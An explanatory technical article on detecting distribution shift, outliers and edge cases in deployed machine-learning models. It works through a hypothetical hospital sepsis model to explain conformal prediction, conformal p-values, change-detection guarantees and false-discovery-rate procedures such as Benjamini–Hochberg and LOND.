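# Detecting and responding to distribution shift, outliers and edge cases at run time with statistical guarantees

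## Shift, outliers and the assumption behind the guarantees

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced a machine-learning system's reference data (data held out from training that represent normal operation) and the process that produces its current inputs. Developers train a model on past cases and test it on further cases from the same source, so the test results describe its behaviour only on cases of that kind. The cases change in use when, for example, a hospital starts to admit older patients, a laboratory replaces an instrument or a new infection spreads. Engineers want to detect both these changes and individual inputs that do not belong while the system is running, and to respond before errors accumulate. Many use rules of thumb, but statisticians have also developed methods whose error rates can be stated in advance and proved, such as a test that raises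 a false alarm on at most 1% of normal inputs. Nearly all of the proofs rely on the same assumption about how old and new data relate.

### A sepsis model and three kinds of shift

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each day the model receives the records of about 1,000 patients (age, vital signs, laboratory results) and returns each patient's probability of developing sepsis. About 40 of the patients develop it. These numbers are invented, but the practice is common. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. According to its developer, that version was in use at 731 hospitals in August 2025. Across the four US health systems in the study,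 between 2.2% and 7.1% of hospital encounters involved sepsis.

Let X be what the model receives about a patient, and Y be whether the patient develops sepsis. Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. For example, our hospital might sign a contract with several care homes and suddenly have much older patients. The number of sepsis cases would probably rise, because older people get sepsis more often, but the risk for a patient of a given age with a given set of signs would stay the same.

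Under label shift, the distribution of Y changes while the distribution of X given Y stays the same. In a bad winter, the hospital sees 80 sepsis cases a day instead of 40. Septic patients look the same as before, but the model's probabilities are now wrong. Suppose a certain combination of signs is ten times as common among patients with sepsis as among patients without it. At 40 cases in 1,000 patients, a patient with those signs has sepsis with probability 400/(400 + 960), or 29%. At 80 in 1,000, the probability is 800/(800 + 920), or 47%. Label shift therefore changes the probability of sepsis given the signs, but the new base rate fully determines that change.

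Concept shift is a change in the distribution of Y given X, usually without any such simple rule behind it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring deployed models, also uses sepsis as its example. Prinster, Han and colleagues imagine a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children. Many more of the children who arrive become dangerously ill, but their ages and fevers are the same as last year's, so monitoring only the inputs would not detect the shift.

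These types are idealised, and moving a model between real hospitals tends to mix them. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared three collections of intensive-care records, one Swiss and two American, with 216,536 stays in all. Between each pair of collections, 18 to 29 of the 48 measurements tested, such as heart rate and blood chemistry, differed significantly in mean, variance, minimum and maximum alike. With samples this large, even small differences can be significant. The two American collections differed on the most measurements, 29, but the difference was medium or large for only seven of them, compared with 16 and 18 in the two comparisons with the Swiss collection.

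The models performed worse in any case. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Models that Tranchellini and colleagues moved unchanged to another data collection scored between about 0.60 and 0.69, while models trained on the full local data scored between 0.70 and 0.77. Some of the local advantage may come from site-specific patterns that would not hold elsewhere. The systematic review *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* raises this caution about local results generally.

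### Shifts, outliers and edge cases

A shift is a property of the stream of patients, so it can occur even when no single patient looks unusual. An 82-year-old with pneumonia is an ordinary patient at our hospital, but a rise from 200 to 600 patients of that age a day is a shift.

An outlier is a single input that does not come from the distribution of the reference data. For example, a nurse might enter a temperature of 102 degrees Fahrenheit in a field that expects Celsius, or a software vendor's test record might end up in the live system. An edge case is a rare input that can still belong to the expected distribution. A hospital may see only three pregnant patients with sickle-cell disease a year. They need good predictions too, but the model's average performance over 1,000 patients a day is almost no guide to its performance on them.

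The distinction matters because the outlier calls for correcting the record or withholding the prediction, while the edge case calls for more data on patients like her, or a doctor's judgment in the meantime. It is often impossible to tell the two apart from the inputs alone, since both fall where the reference data are thin. A test that flags 1% of normal patients will flag about ten a day at this hospital, and unusual but legitimate patients are likely to be over-represented among them.

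### Why the failures are silent

A conventional program often stops with an error when it receives input it cannot handle, but a predictive model multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives and returns a probability. It applies the same arithmetic to the 102 in the Fahrenheit record as it would have applied to the Celsius value, 39. A high probability also doesn't show that the case is familiar. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a neural network's class probabilities are not guaranteed to be any good, because the network may have overfitted its training data.

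Shift can be hard to notice in real deployments. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the score threshold (from 0 to 100) that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, even though the model had been fine-tuned on each site's own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases without any error message.

Change over time can be just as hard to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, an older study, examined a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. On patients from 2017–2019, the model missed one more case among every 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among every 89 without it than it did on patients from the training period. A doctor on the ward would be unlikely to notice that difference from memory,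 so someone has to count the errors.

Counting requires outcomes, which are known only later. The clinical definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a suspected infection, which means a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, the first given between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. It also requires signs of organ dysfunction between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. A hospital may therefore have to wait a day or more to learn whether a prediction was right. The definition also depends on what doctors order, so a new policy on cultures would cause a concept shift by changing the recorded outcomes of otherwise identical patients, even if the disease stayed the same.

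Some outcomes can never be known. When an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient stays well, nobody can find out whether the patient would have developed sepsis without them.

### Exchangeability

Data Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the indices, the reordered sequence Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n) has the same joint distribution as the original. For example, if 100 patient records are exchangeable and someone erases their dates and shuffles them, no statistician could pick out the newest with better than a one-in-100 chance.

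Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but values that depend on each other can be exchangeable too. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of two binary values that are (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. The values are dependent, since they usually differ, but swapping them doesn't change these probabilities.

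The guarantees start from exchangeability because it determines how ranks behave. Suppose 99 reference patients and one new patient are each scored by how strange their case looks. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new patient is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance of landing among the five strangest is exactly 5%. The argument doesn't require knowing how the scores are distributed, and it works for a bad model as well as a good one. Exchangeability lets a hospital apply a measurement on past patients to future ones, and *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the assumption the same role.

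Exchangeability can fail even when nothing in the outside world changes. Training cases make poor reference data because a model usually fits cases it has already seen better than new ones, so new patients would look unusual by comparison. Repeated scores from the same patient can also break exchangeability. The Epic model produces a score every 15 minutes, and Wong and colleagues counted a median of 93 predictions per patient at Michigan. Scores from one person resemble each other far more than scores from different people do, so a hospital that pooled them would have much less reference data than it appeared to have, and the order of the scores would matter. Using one record per patient avoids this problem.

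### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses the argument about ranks to produce a prediction set, a set of possible answers meant to contain the true one at a stated rate. Developers split the available data, train the model on one part and keep the other as reference data, also called calibration data. Our hospital keeps data from 99 patients whose outcomes it knows.

It then needs a nonconformity score, a number that measures how unusual a data point is according to the model. In their opening example, Angelopoulos and Bates use a simple score, one minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If a patient developed sepsis and the model had put the probability of sepsis at 0.90, the score is 0.10. If the model had put it at 0.15, the score is 0.85.

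The hospital computes this score for all 99 reference patients and sorts the results from smallest to largest. Let α be the error rate it will tolerate, here 5%, and n the number of reference patients. The threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The formula uses n + 1 because the new patient will be the hundredth member of the ranking. Suppose the threshold is 0.70.

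When a new patient arrives, the hospital scores both answers and keeps any that score at most 0.70, meaning those with a probability of at least 0.30. A patient with a predicted sepsis probability of 0.08 gets the set {no sepsis}, and one with 0.85 gets {sepsis}. A patient with 0.45 gets {sepsis, no sepsis}, which shows that the model cannot separate the two answers.

If the 99 reference patients and the new one are exchangeable, the set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and Bates also give an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which holds when no scores are tied. Coverage, the rate at which the sets contain the truth, is therefore between 95% and 96% here. A useless model gets the same guarantee, but its sets contain both answers most of the time.

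The probability is an average over the draw of the reference patients and of the new patient. It is not guaranteed for a particular patient, such as the person in bed 12, and the 5% of misses may fall mostly on one group of patients. It is also not guaranteed for a particular set of 99 reference patients, because an unlucky draw can leave the threshold somewhat too low.

### One p-value, worked through

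The same ranking yields a conformal p-value, which expresses the rank of a new score as a fraction. Angelopoulos and colleagues define it as

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

A new patient has a predicted sepsis probability of 0.15. The answer "sepsis" therefore has a strangeness score of 0.85. Of the 99 reference scores, 2 are at least as large, so p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The answer "no sepsis" has a score of 0.15. If 19 reference scores are at least that large, p = (19 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.20.

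A prediction set contains every answer whose p-value exceeds α. At α = 0.05 the hospital drops "sepsis" and keeps "no sepsis", as it would have with the threshold of 0.70. The added 1 in the numerator counts the new case itself, so the smallest possible p-value with 99 patients is 0.01. Without the added 1, a score larger than all the others would get a p-value of zero, which would imply that the answer is impossible, a conclusion that data from 99 patients cannot justify.

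The p-value of 0.03 means that, under exchangeability, the outcome that really occurs would look this strange or stranger in at most 3% of new cases. It is not the probability that the patient has sepsis, which the model put at 0.15. Even at a hospital where nothing has changed, as many as 30 patients a day, on average, would have a p-value this low. Statisticians treat exchangeability as the null hypothesis and a small p-value as evidence against it, as Prinster and colleagues do. But a single small p-value is weak evidence of a shift, and tests on a stream have to combine many p-values.

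### What happens when the patients change

Before the care-home contract began, 80% of the patients were under 70 and 20% were 70 or older. Suppose that, at the threshold of 0.70, the prediction set leaves out the true outcome for 2% of the younger patients and 17% of the older ones, whose illnesses are harder to assess. On an ordinary day with 1,000 patients, that means 16 misses among the 800 younger patients and 34 among the 200 older ones, or 50 in total, so coverage is the promised 95%.

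After the contract, 40% of the patients are under 70 and 60% are older. The model, the threshold, and the risk and miss rate within each age group have not changed. The hospital now has 8 misses among 400 younger patients and 102 among 600 older ones, or 110 in 1,000. Coverage has dropped to 89%, but every screen still labels the sets 95%.

The ranking argument fails at its first step because a new patient is no longer equally likely to hold any rank among the reference patients. Older patients tend to have larger scores and now arrive three times as often. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same two-group example to explain why the unweighted method fails. When the easy group is over-represented in the data used to compute the threshold, the threshold comes out too low. Angelopoulos and Bates give a medical example in which a hospital calibrates an MRI-reading model on equal numbers of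 infants and adults, then uses it where 95% of patients are adults.

Theory still guarantees some coverage after a shift, but very little. A bound in Angelopoulos and Bates subtracts from the promised coverage roughly twice the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Here that distance is 0.4, the rise in the share of older patients from 20% to 60%. With 99 equally weighted reference patients, the bound guarantees only about 16% coverage, while the actual coverage is 89%. The gap is large because the bound must hold for the worst shift of that size, and this one is much milder.

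A shift can also be harmless. If the hospital had instead opened a clinic for students, and the share of patients under 70 had risen to 95%, exchangeability would still have failed, but coverage would have risen to about 97%.

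## Choosing a guarantee and preparing the reference data

The 95% on the hospital's screens was a guarantee about average coverage, and it held only while the patient population stayed the same. Some other guarantees hold even when the population changes, and some apply to a monitoring system's alarms rather than a model's predictions. The hospital has to choose a guarantee first, because the choice determines which data it must collect and how soon it must learn which patients developed sepsis.

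### Five promises

The table compares five guarantees, with example numbers. Risk is the expected value of a chosen loss, here the rate at which prediction sets miss the true value. A false alarm is an alarm that a monitor raises when nothing has changed.

| Promise | What it assumes | True outcomes needed | A useless system that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage: a new set contains the truth with probability at least 95% | Reference patients and new patients are exchangeable | For reference patients only | Returns both answers for everyone |
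| Long-run error frequency: the share of sets that miss approaches 5% | Nothing about how the patients change | After each prediction, before the next | Returns both answers for 19 patients and neither for the 20th |
| Chance of ever raising a false alarm: at most 5% | A stated model of the normal stream, such as exchangeability, is right until the change | Only if the monitor scores losses, and then as they arrive | Never raises an alarm |
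| Average time between false alarms: at least 100 days | The same | The same | Raises an alarm every 100 days, whatever the data |
| High-probability bound on risk: for at least 95% of reference sets, the risk is at most 5% | All patients are independent draws from one unchanging distribution | For reference patients only | Returns both answers for everyone |

Each guarantee limits one kind of error but does not ensure that the system is useful, so engineers also need a number that measures usefulness. For a coverage or risk guarantee, this is the typical size of the prediction sets. For a false-alarm guarantee, it is the detection delay, which is the number of observations between a change and the alarm.

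A guarantee on long-run error frequency has the advantage of not requiring exchangeability. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) enlarges its prediction sets after a miss and shrinks them after a success, and its long-run coverage is correct on any sequence of data. But *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) points out that the proof uses almost nothing about the predictor, so even random sets satisfy the bound. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) notes that methods based on this one sometimes return infinite or empty sets. A more practical difficulty for our hospital is that it learns an outcome after a day or more, and by then the model has scored another 1,000 patients.

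This promise also makes coverage less accurate when the data are stable. Over 10,000 patients with a 5% error rate, chance alone makes the number of misses vary around 500 with a standard deviation of about 22. Over a million patients, the standard deviation is about 218. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) gives a bound for a version of the adaptive method with a constant step size. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, the number of misses is never more than 21 away from its target, even after a million patients. The method can hold the count that tightly only by offsetting chance fluctuations, so its threshold never settles. Gui and colleagues prove that a method can avoid this loss of accuracy, up to a constant factor, if the promised gap between actual and target error rates shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number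 of patients, which is the rate at which chance fluctuations in the error rate shrink. A stricter promise makes coverage less accurate on stable data.

A guarantee on the average time to a false alarm (the average run length) does not keep the chance of one low. Suppose a monitor runs an independent test each day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm. Its average run length is 100 days, but the chance of a false alarm within those 100 days is 63%, and one is certain eventually if the monitor keeps running, as Song (2026) explains in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*.

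A monitor that averages 100 days before a false alarm can also have a 50% chance of raising one on the first day. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, constructs such a rule, an "early-alarm lottery" that ignores the data. Scaled to an average of 100 days, it tosses a coin on day one, raises an alarm at once on heads and waits until day 199 on tails. *E-detectors* (2022) introduced a kind of monitor that cannot behave this way. If its threshold guarantees an average of b days, the chance of a false alarm by day t is at most t/b, which is 1% on the first day when b is 100.

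Bounding the chance of ever raising a false alarm is stricter than bounding the average time to a false alarm, and it makes the hospital slower to detect late changes. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) builds both kinds of monitor from the same evidence. The monitor that controls the average time adds up the evidence for a change on each past day with equal weight. For the stricter guarantee, the weights must sum to at most 1 over all future days. If day s gets weight 1/(s(s + 1)), a change on day 1 gets half the total weight and a change on day 300 gets about one part in 90,000, so the monitor needs far stronger evidence to detect the later change.

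A hospital that will run the monitor for years and loses a morning's work to each false alarm is probably better off with the average. If an alarm switches the model off automatically, the stricter guarantee may be worth the delay. For a 90-day trial, the hospital can bound the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period, a criterion that Song places between the two.

The last promise in the table concerns a threshold that the hospital sets once. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of this promise, in which engineers use labelled reference data to find thresholds that keep the risk below a level ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Average coverage lets good reference sets make up for bad ones, whereas this promise limits how often a bad one occurs. The hospital will probably draw only one reference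 set, so it should know how bad an unlucky one can be.

### How much reference data is enough

Suppose the scores of n reference patients are drawn independently from a continuous distribution F. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Once the hospital has fixed the threshold, its coverage is F(threshold), the share of all future scores at or below it.

Now replace each score S by its percentile, U = F(S). These percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the model, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of the n percentiles. For that one to lie close to a value t, k − 1 of the others must fall below t and n − k above it. The probability density of the coverage is therefore proportional to

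t^(k − 1) × (1 − t)^(n − k),

which is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the average coverage that the conformal guarantee promises. Its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), apart from the rounding of k. At a 90% target, the standard deviation is √(0.09/102), or about 3 percentage points, with 100 reference patients. With 1,000 it is √(0.09/1,002), or about 1 point.

With a small reference set, coverage can fall well below the target. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that with 30 reference points and a 90% target, coverage falls below 85% for about 15% of reference sets and below 80% for about 4%. By the same formula, with 100 points, coverage falls below 85% for about 5.5% of sets. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 points for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

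A hospital can also choose the size of its reference set from the precision it needs. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* tabulates the smallest set for a chosen margin and probability. By a normal approximation, a 90% chance of coverage within 2 percentage points of 90% requires about 600 patients. Halving the margin quadruples the number required, so a margin of 1 point requires about 2,400.

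If the hospital cannot get more data, it can choose a higher threshold. With 100 reference patients, the usual threshold is the 91st smallest score, and about 45% of reference sets then give less than 90% coverage. If the hospital uses the 95th smallest score instead, only about 6% do, but the prediction sets are larger, with average coverage of 94%. This is a high-probability bound on risk, where the risk is the miss rate. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also proposes a modified quantile, because coverage varies so much between reference sets of 100 points that the average is a poor guide to the coverage a user will get.

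All these numbers assume that patients are independent. Ramos and colleagues show that dependence among the reference scores changes the Beta distribution. Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 patients in 50 groups of 20, each group from one ward on one day, and two patients in the same group have a correlation of 0.1 in whether their scores exceed the threshold. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 1,000 patients carry as much information as 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 345, independent patients. The standard deviation of coverage rises from 1 point to about 1.6.

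The hospital should therefore draw the 1,000 patients from many days and wards rather than from a single day, but not from before a known change, such as the introduction of a new laboratory analyser. It should also check for faulty records, since outliers in the reference data make new outliers look ordinary.

### Deciding what to score

A monitor compares numbers that represent each patient. These can be the inputs, the model's internal representation (the values a neural network computes on the way to its answer), the outputs or the losses, and the choice limits which changes the monitor can detect. Song proves that if a change leaves the distribution of the chosen numbers unchanged, a test that uses only those numbers detects the change no more often than its permitted false-alarm rate, so collecting more data does not help.

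For example, an interface fault might attach each patient's temperature to the next patient's record. The hospital-wide distribution of each measurement would stay the same, so tests that examine one measurement at a time would miss the fault, however long they ran. A test on pairs of measurements could find it, because fever would no longer be associated with a fast pulse.

Summaries can also hide a change. In one simulation by Song, a test on the sum of 200 measurements detected 443 of 500 changes when every measurement shifted up by the same small amount, but only 34 of 500 when half shifted up and half shifted down by that amount. That is not far above the 25 detections that a 5% false-alarm rate would produce.

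A monitor shouldn't necessarily score every measurement. In another of Song's simulations, only the correlations among five measurements changed. A test based on each observation's nearest neighbours detected 90% of the changes when given only those five, but 12% when given 50 measurements and 6% when given 200, because the irrelevant measurements obscured the change. More measurements did help when all of them changed.

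The model computes its internal representation and outputs from the inputs, so a concept shift that doesn't show in the inputs, such as the strain that is severe in children, doesn't show in the representation or outputs either. Losses are computed from both predictions and outcomes, so they can reveal such a shift and directly measure whether the model has become worse, but they arrive late.

Monitoring outputs has a different weakness. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for evaluating data, describes a monitor that tracks a classifier's uncertainty. It raises fewer irrelevant alarms because it doesn't respond to changes that leave the model's confidence unaffected, such as different lighting in a photograph, but it also misses cases in which the model is confident and wrong. DataEval recommends comparing label frequencies as a simple addition. In our hospital,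 this comparison would show a jump from 40 to 80 sepsis cases a day as soon as the outcomes were known.

The hospital could sensibly use one monitor on inputs or internal representations, for early warning, and another on losses. If it wants a total false-alarm probability of 5%, it can set each monitor's to 2.5%. Engineers should choose the scores using data outside the reference set, for the same reason that training cases make poor reference data.

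### Checks before launch

The first check tests only whether the code is correct. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend saving all the scores, splitting them at random into reference and test sets at least 100 times, and confirming that coverage averages close to the target. Because shuffling makes the scores exchangeable, this check can pass even if the patients changed completely halfway through the year. The hospital therefore also needs to replay the data in time order. It might calibrate on patients from January to June, then run the data from July onwards through the system as if live, releasing each outcome only when the staff would have known it.

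The coverage measured in a replay is noisy. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that a finite test set adds to the variation described by the Beta distribution. With 1,000 reference patients, 200 replayed patients and a 90% target, the combined standard deviation is about 2.3 points, so a measured coverage of 87% does not indicate a fault.

Engineers should replay the complete alarm rule, including every check of the data. Song set thresholds for tests that compared the data before and after one fixed time, and the tests had false-alarm rates of about 5%. When Song used the same tests and thresholds to search 73 possible change times, the rates rose to 30–51%.

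Next, engineers inject changes whose timing they know. *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, a tutorial for the Python library MAPIE, does this with simulated data. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the live error rate exceeds 13%. It raised no alarm on a stable stream of 800 labelled cases, and it detected both an abrupt shift and a slow drift. This demonstrates the procedure, but one stream of each kind is too few to estimate reliably how often it fails.

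Our hospital could inject faults such as converting some temperatures to Fahrenheit, tripling the share of patients over 70 and attaching temperatures to the wrong records. It should repeat each injection at many different times and report missed changes alongside the detection delay. In one of Song's experiments, a test located the changes it found to within a median of two observations, but it missed about a third of all changes. Injections also cover only faults that somebody thought of.

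Serial dependence needs a separate check, because neighbouring scores can be correlated even when the distribution has not changed. Patients who arrive around the same time may be part of the same outbreak or be measured with the same badly calibrated instrument, and their labels may be correlated if their outcome windows overlap. A simple test is to put the scores in time order and compute the correlation between each score and the next. For 1,000 independent scores, this correlation should be within about 0.06 of zero 95% of the time. Checking for weekly patterns also requires the correlation between scores seven days apart.

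Ignoring dependence between observations can make the false-alarm rate much higher than intended. Song simulated 1,000 sequences that contained no change but had a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring values. A test that assumed the order of the values was arbitrary should have rejected 5% of the sequences, but it rejected 48.8%. Shuffling intact blocks of observations lowered the false-alarm rate to 10.4% with blocks of five and 4.5% with blocks of 20. But the longer blocks also cut the detection rate for real changes from 70% to 22%, because a sequence of 120 observations contains only six blocks of 20.

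Suppose the monitor finally passes 50 independent replays of one normal week each, without a single alarm. If the true chance of a false alarm in a week is p, the chance of 50 quiet weeks is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

So the replays are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 5.8% a week, or about three false alarms a year. One alarm in the 50 replays would have raised this limit to about 9.1%. The same calculation applies to injections, so detecting all 50 injected changes still allows a miss rate as high as 5.8%.

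To bring the limit below 1% a week, the hospital would need 299 quiet replays, each from a separate week, which would take nearly six years of records. Resampling the same 50 weeks can't replace them because the copies are not independent. Records from six years ago also may not represent the hospital as it is today. For rates that low, the hospital has to rely on a proof and use the replays to look for violations of the proof's assumptions.

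## Testing whether a single input is an outlier

A monitor of the hospital's whole stream will usually miss a single record with a temperature of 102 in a Celsius field. To catch it, the hospital needs to test each record separately, with a known chance of flagging a normal patient.

### From a score to a test

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build such a test from almost any outlier score. As in split conformal prediction, developers train a model on one part of a set of normal records and score the other part to obtain the reference data. Training requires no outliers. The score uses only the inputs, so it is available as soon as a record arrives. The hospital then computes the conformal p-value of each new record.

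The null hypothesis is that the new record comes from the same distribution as the reference records. If the hospital flags every record with p ≤ 0.01, it flags a normal record with probability at most 1%. This guarantee does not limit how many outliers the test misses. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it but catch only 1% of outliers. The share of outliers that a test catches is its power, which depends on how well the score separates outliers from normal records.

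Like average coverage, the 1% false-positive rate is an average over possible reference sets. With 999 reference records, the rate for a particular set has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a hospital expecting ten false flags a day could easily average seven or 13 for as long as it uses the same reference set. The relative error is larger at stricter thresholds. Bates and colleagues note that when the nominal rate is 1%, the actual rate could quite possibly exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 reference points.

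Raising each p-value by a safety margin protects against unlucky reference sets. For a chosen share of reference sets, say 90%, the adjusted p-values are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 reference points, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, to about 0.0046.

### Why the p-values depend on each other

If the reference set happens to contain too few strange-looking patients, every new patient ranks as stranger than they should, and all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two normal patients have a correlation of 1/(n + 2) for n reference records, or about 0.001 when n is 999.

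That correlation is negligible for two patients, but 1,000 patients form about half a million pairs. Fisher's combination test, a standard test for whether a batch contains any outliers, sums the logarithms of the p-values and assumes they are independent. When the batch is as large as the reference set, the correlations double the variance of the sum. By the formula in Bates and colleagues, which is exact only for large samples, a test designed to raise a false alarm on 5% of batches then does so on about 12%. For the worst tenth of reference sets, the rate is at least 36%. If the batch is three times as large as the reference set, the average rate is 20.5%.

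### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

At a threshold of 0.01, the hospital flags about ten normal patients a day. If it also flags five true outliers, about two thirds of its flags are false. The staff who check the flags may care more about this share than about the false-positive rate. The false-discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false, counting the share as zero when a batch has no flags.

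The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a target α in a batch of m records:

1. Compute a p-value for each record and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with αk/m, for every k from 1 to m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag the k records with the smallest p-values, or none if no p-value met its limit.

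With 1,000 patients and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and so on. Suppose the six smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.0009. The fourth exceeds its limit of 0.0004, the fifth equals its limit of 0.0005, and the sixth and all later ones exceed theirs. The largest k for which the kth p-value is within its limit is therefore 5, so the hospital flags the first five records, including the fourth.

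If the hospital flagged everyone with a p-value of at most t, it would flag at most 1,000 × t normal patients on average. At t = 0.0005, that is half a patient, which is 10% of the total if the hospital flags five people. This argument is only rough because the procedure sets t based on the data.

The full proof must also account for the shared reference set, which Bates and colleagues show produces only positive dependence among the p-values. When one normal patient's p-value is small, the others tend to be small too, so the procedure tends to flag more records. Each false flag is then a smaller share of all flags, which keeps the expected share of false flags below the target. The proof requires normal patients to be independent of each other and of the reference data, which an outbreak could violate.

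On a day without outliers, every flag is false, so the share of false flags is 100% if the procedure flags anybody and zero otherwise. A 10% target therefore means that the procedure flags anybody on at most 10% of such days, averaged over reference sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) treats this reliance on averages as a limitation of existing methods and instead bounds the actual proportion of false flags.

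Experiments by Bates and colleagues show that the guarantee can hold even when the procedure catches few outliers. They applied the procedure, with a correction for the share of normal points, to seven benchmark data sets, with a target of at most 20% false flags. The average share of false flags was about 20% or lower on all seven. But the same outlier model caught 98% of the outliers in one data set, 68% of fraudulent credit-card transactions, 18% of the outliers in mammography data and none in another set. With the mammography data, the share of false flags was nearly 29% or more for the worst tenth of reference sets. Adjusting the p-values for unlucky reference sets fixed this problem, but it could greatly reduce power, as on a data set of handwritten digits, where power fell from 42% to 10%.

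### What a large batch costs

A single outlier among 1,000 patients has to meet the first limit, 0.0001, if no other p-value is small enough to help. With n reference records, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the hospital needs at least 9,999 records to be able to flag the outlier. Collecting ten days of patient records is not hard, but somebody has to be confident that the records are normal.

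With 999 reference records, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is the limit for k = 10, so the procedure must flag at least ten records or none. Deng and Fu (2026) point out in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that the records don't all need the smallest possible p-value. Twenty records with p-values of 0.002 would also meet their limit. But if five Fahrenheit records arrive on an otherwise ordinary day, the hospital will probably flag none of them, even if each is stranger than all 999 reference patients.

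Smaller batches help with this problem but weaken the guarantee. In a batch of 100 patients, the first limit is 0.001, which a lone outlier can reach with 999 reference records. But the 10% target applies to each batch separately, so on a day without outliers, about one of the ten batches would contain a false flag. A single batch of 1,000 would produce false flags on at most one such day in ten. With only 999 reference records, it would produce them on about one such day in 1,000, because a false flag would usually require the ten strangest of all 1,999 records to be new patients.

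The hospital can also randomise the p-values. For a record that is stranger than all 999 reference patients, it draws a random number between 0 and 0.001 instead of assigning 0.001. Deng and Fu prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false-discovery rate if the draws are independent. A lone outlier then has a one-in-ten chance of meeting the limit of 0.0001, which it could never meet before, but a normal patient who outranks the whole reference set has the same chance. Deng and Fu also show that giving the smallest draws to the strangest patients can break the guarantee. They conclude that randomisation doesn't generally replace a larger reference set.

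### When patients arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs the complete batch, but the sepsis model scores each patient on arrival. If the hospital waited until midnight to look for outliers, doctors would already have acted on the bad predictions.

An online procedure decides about each patient without knowing the later p-values. One simple rule, called LOND, divides the target α among the patients using weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to at most 1. It flags patient t if

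p_t ≤ α × w_t × (D + 1),

where D is the number of flags so far. The proof is short. If the rule flags patient t, the final number of flags is at least D + 1, so a false flag there adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the final share of false flags. Its probability is at most α × w_t × (D + 1). The expected contribution of patient t is therefore at most α × w_t, and these contributions add up to at most α.

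Without a flag, the weights eventually become too small for the rule to flag anyone. With 9,999 reference records and a target of 10%, at most 1,000 patients can have a limit of at least 0.0001, the smallest possible p-value, before the first flag. If none of them is flagged, the rule can never flag anyone. The hospital could restart the rule each morning with equal weights for the day's 1,000 patients. The limit would be 0.0001 until the first flag, 0.0002 until the second, and so on, and the guarantee would apply to each day separately. Running Benjamini–Hochberg at midnight would flag the same records and possibly more, because later flags would also raise the limit for earlier patients.

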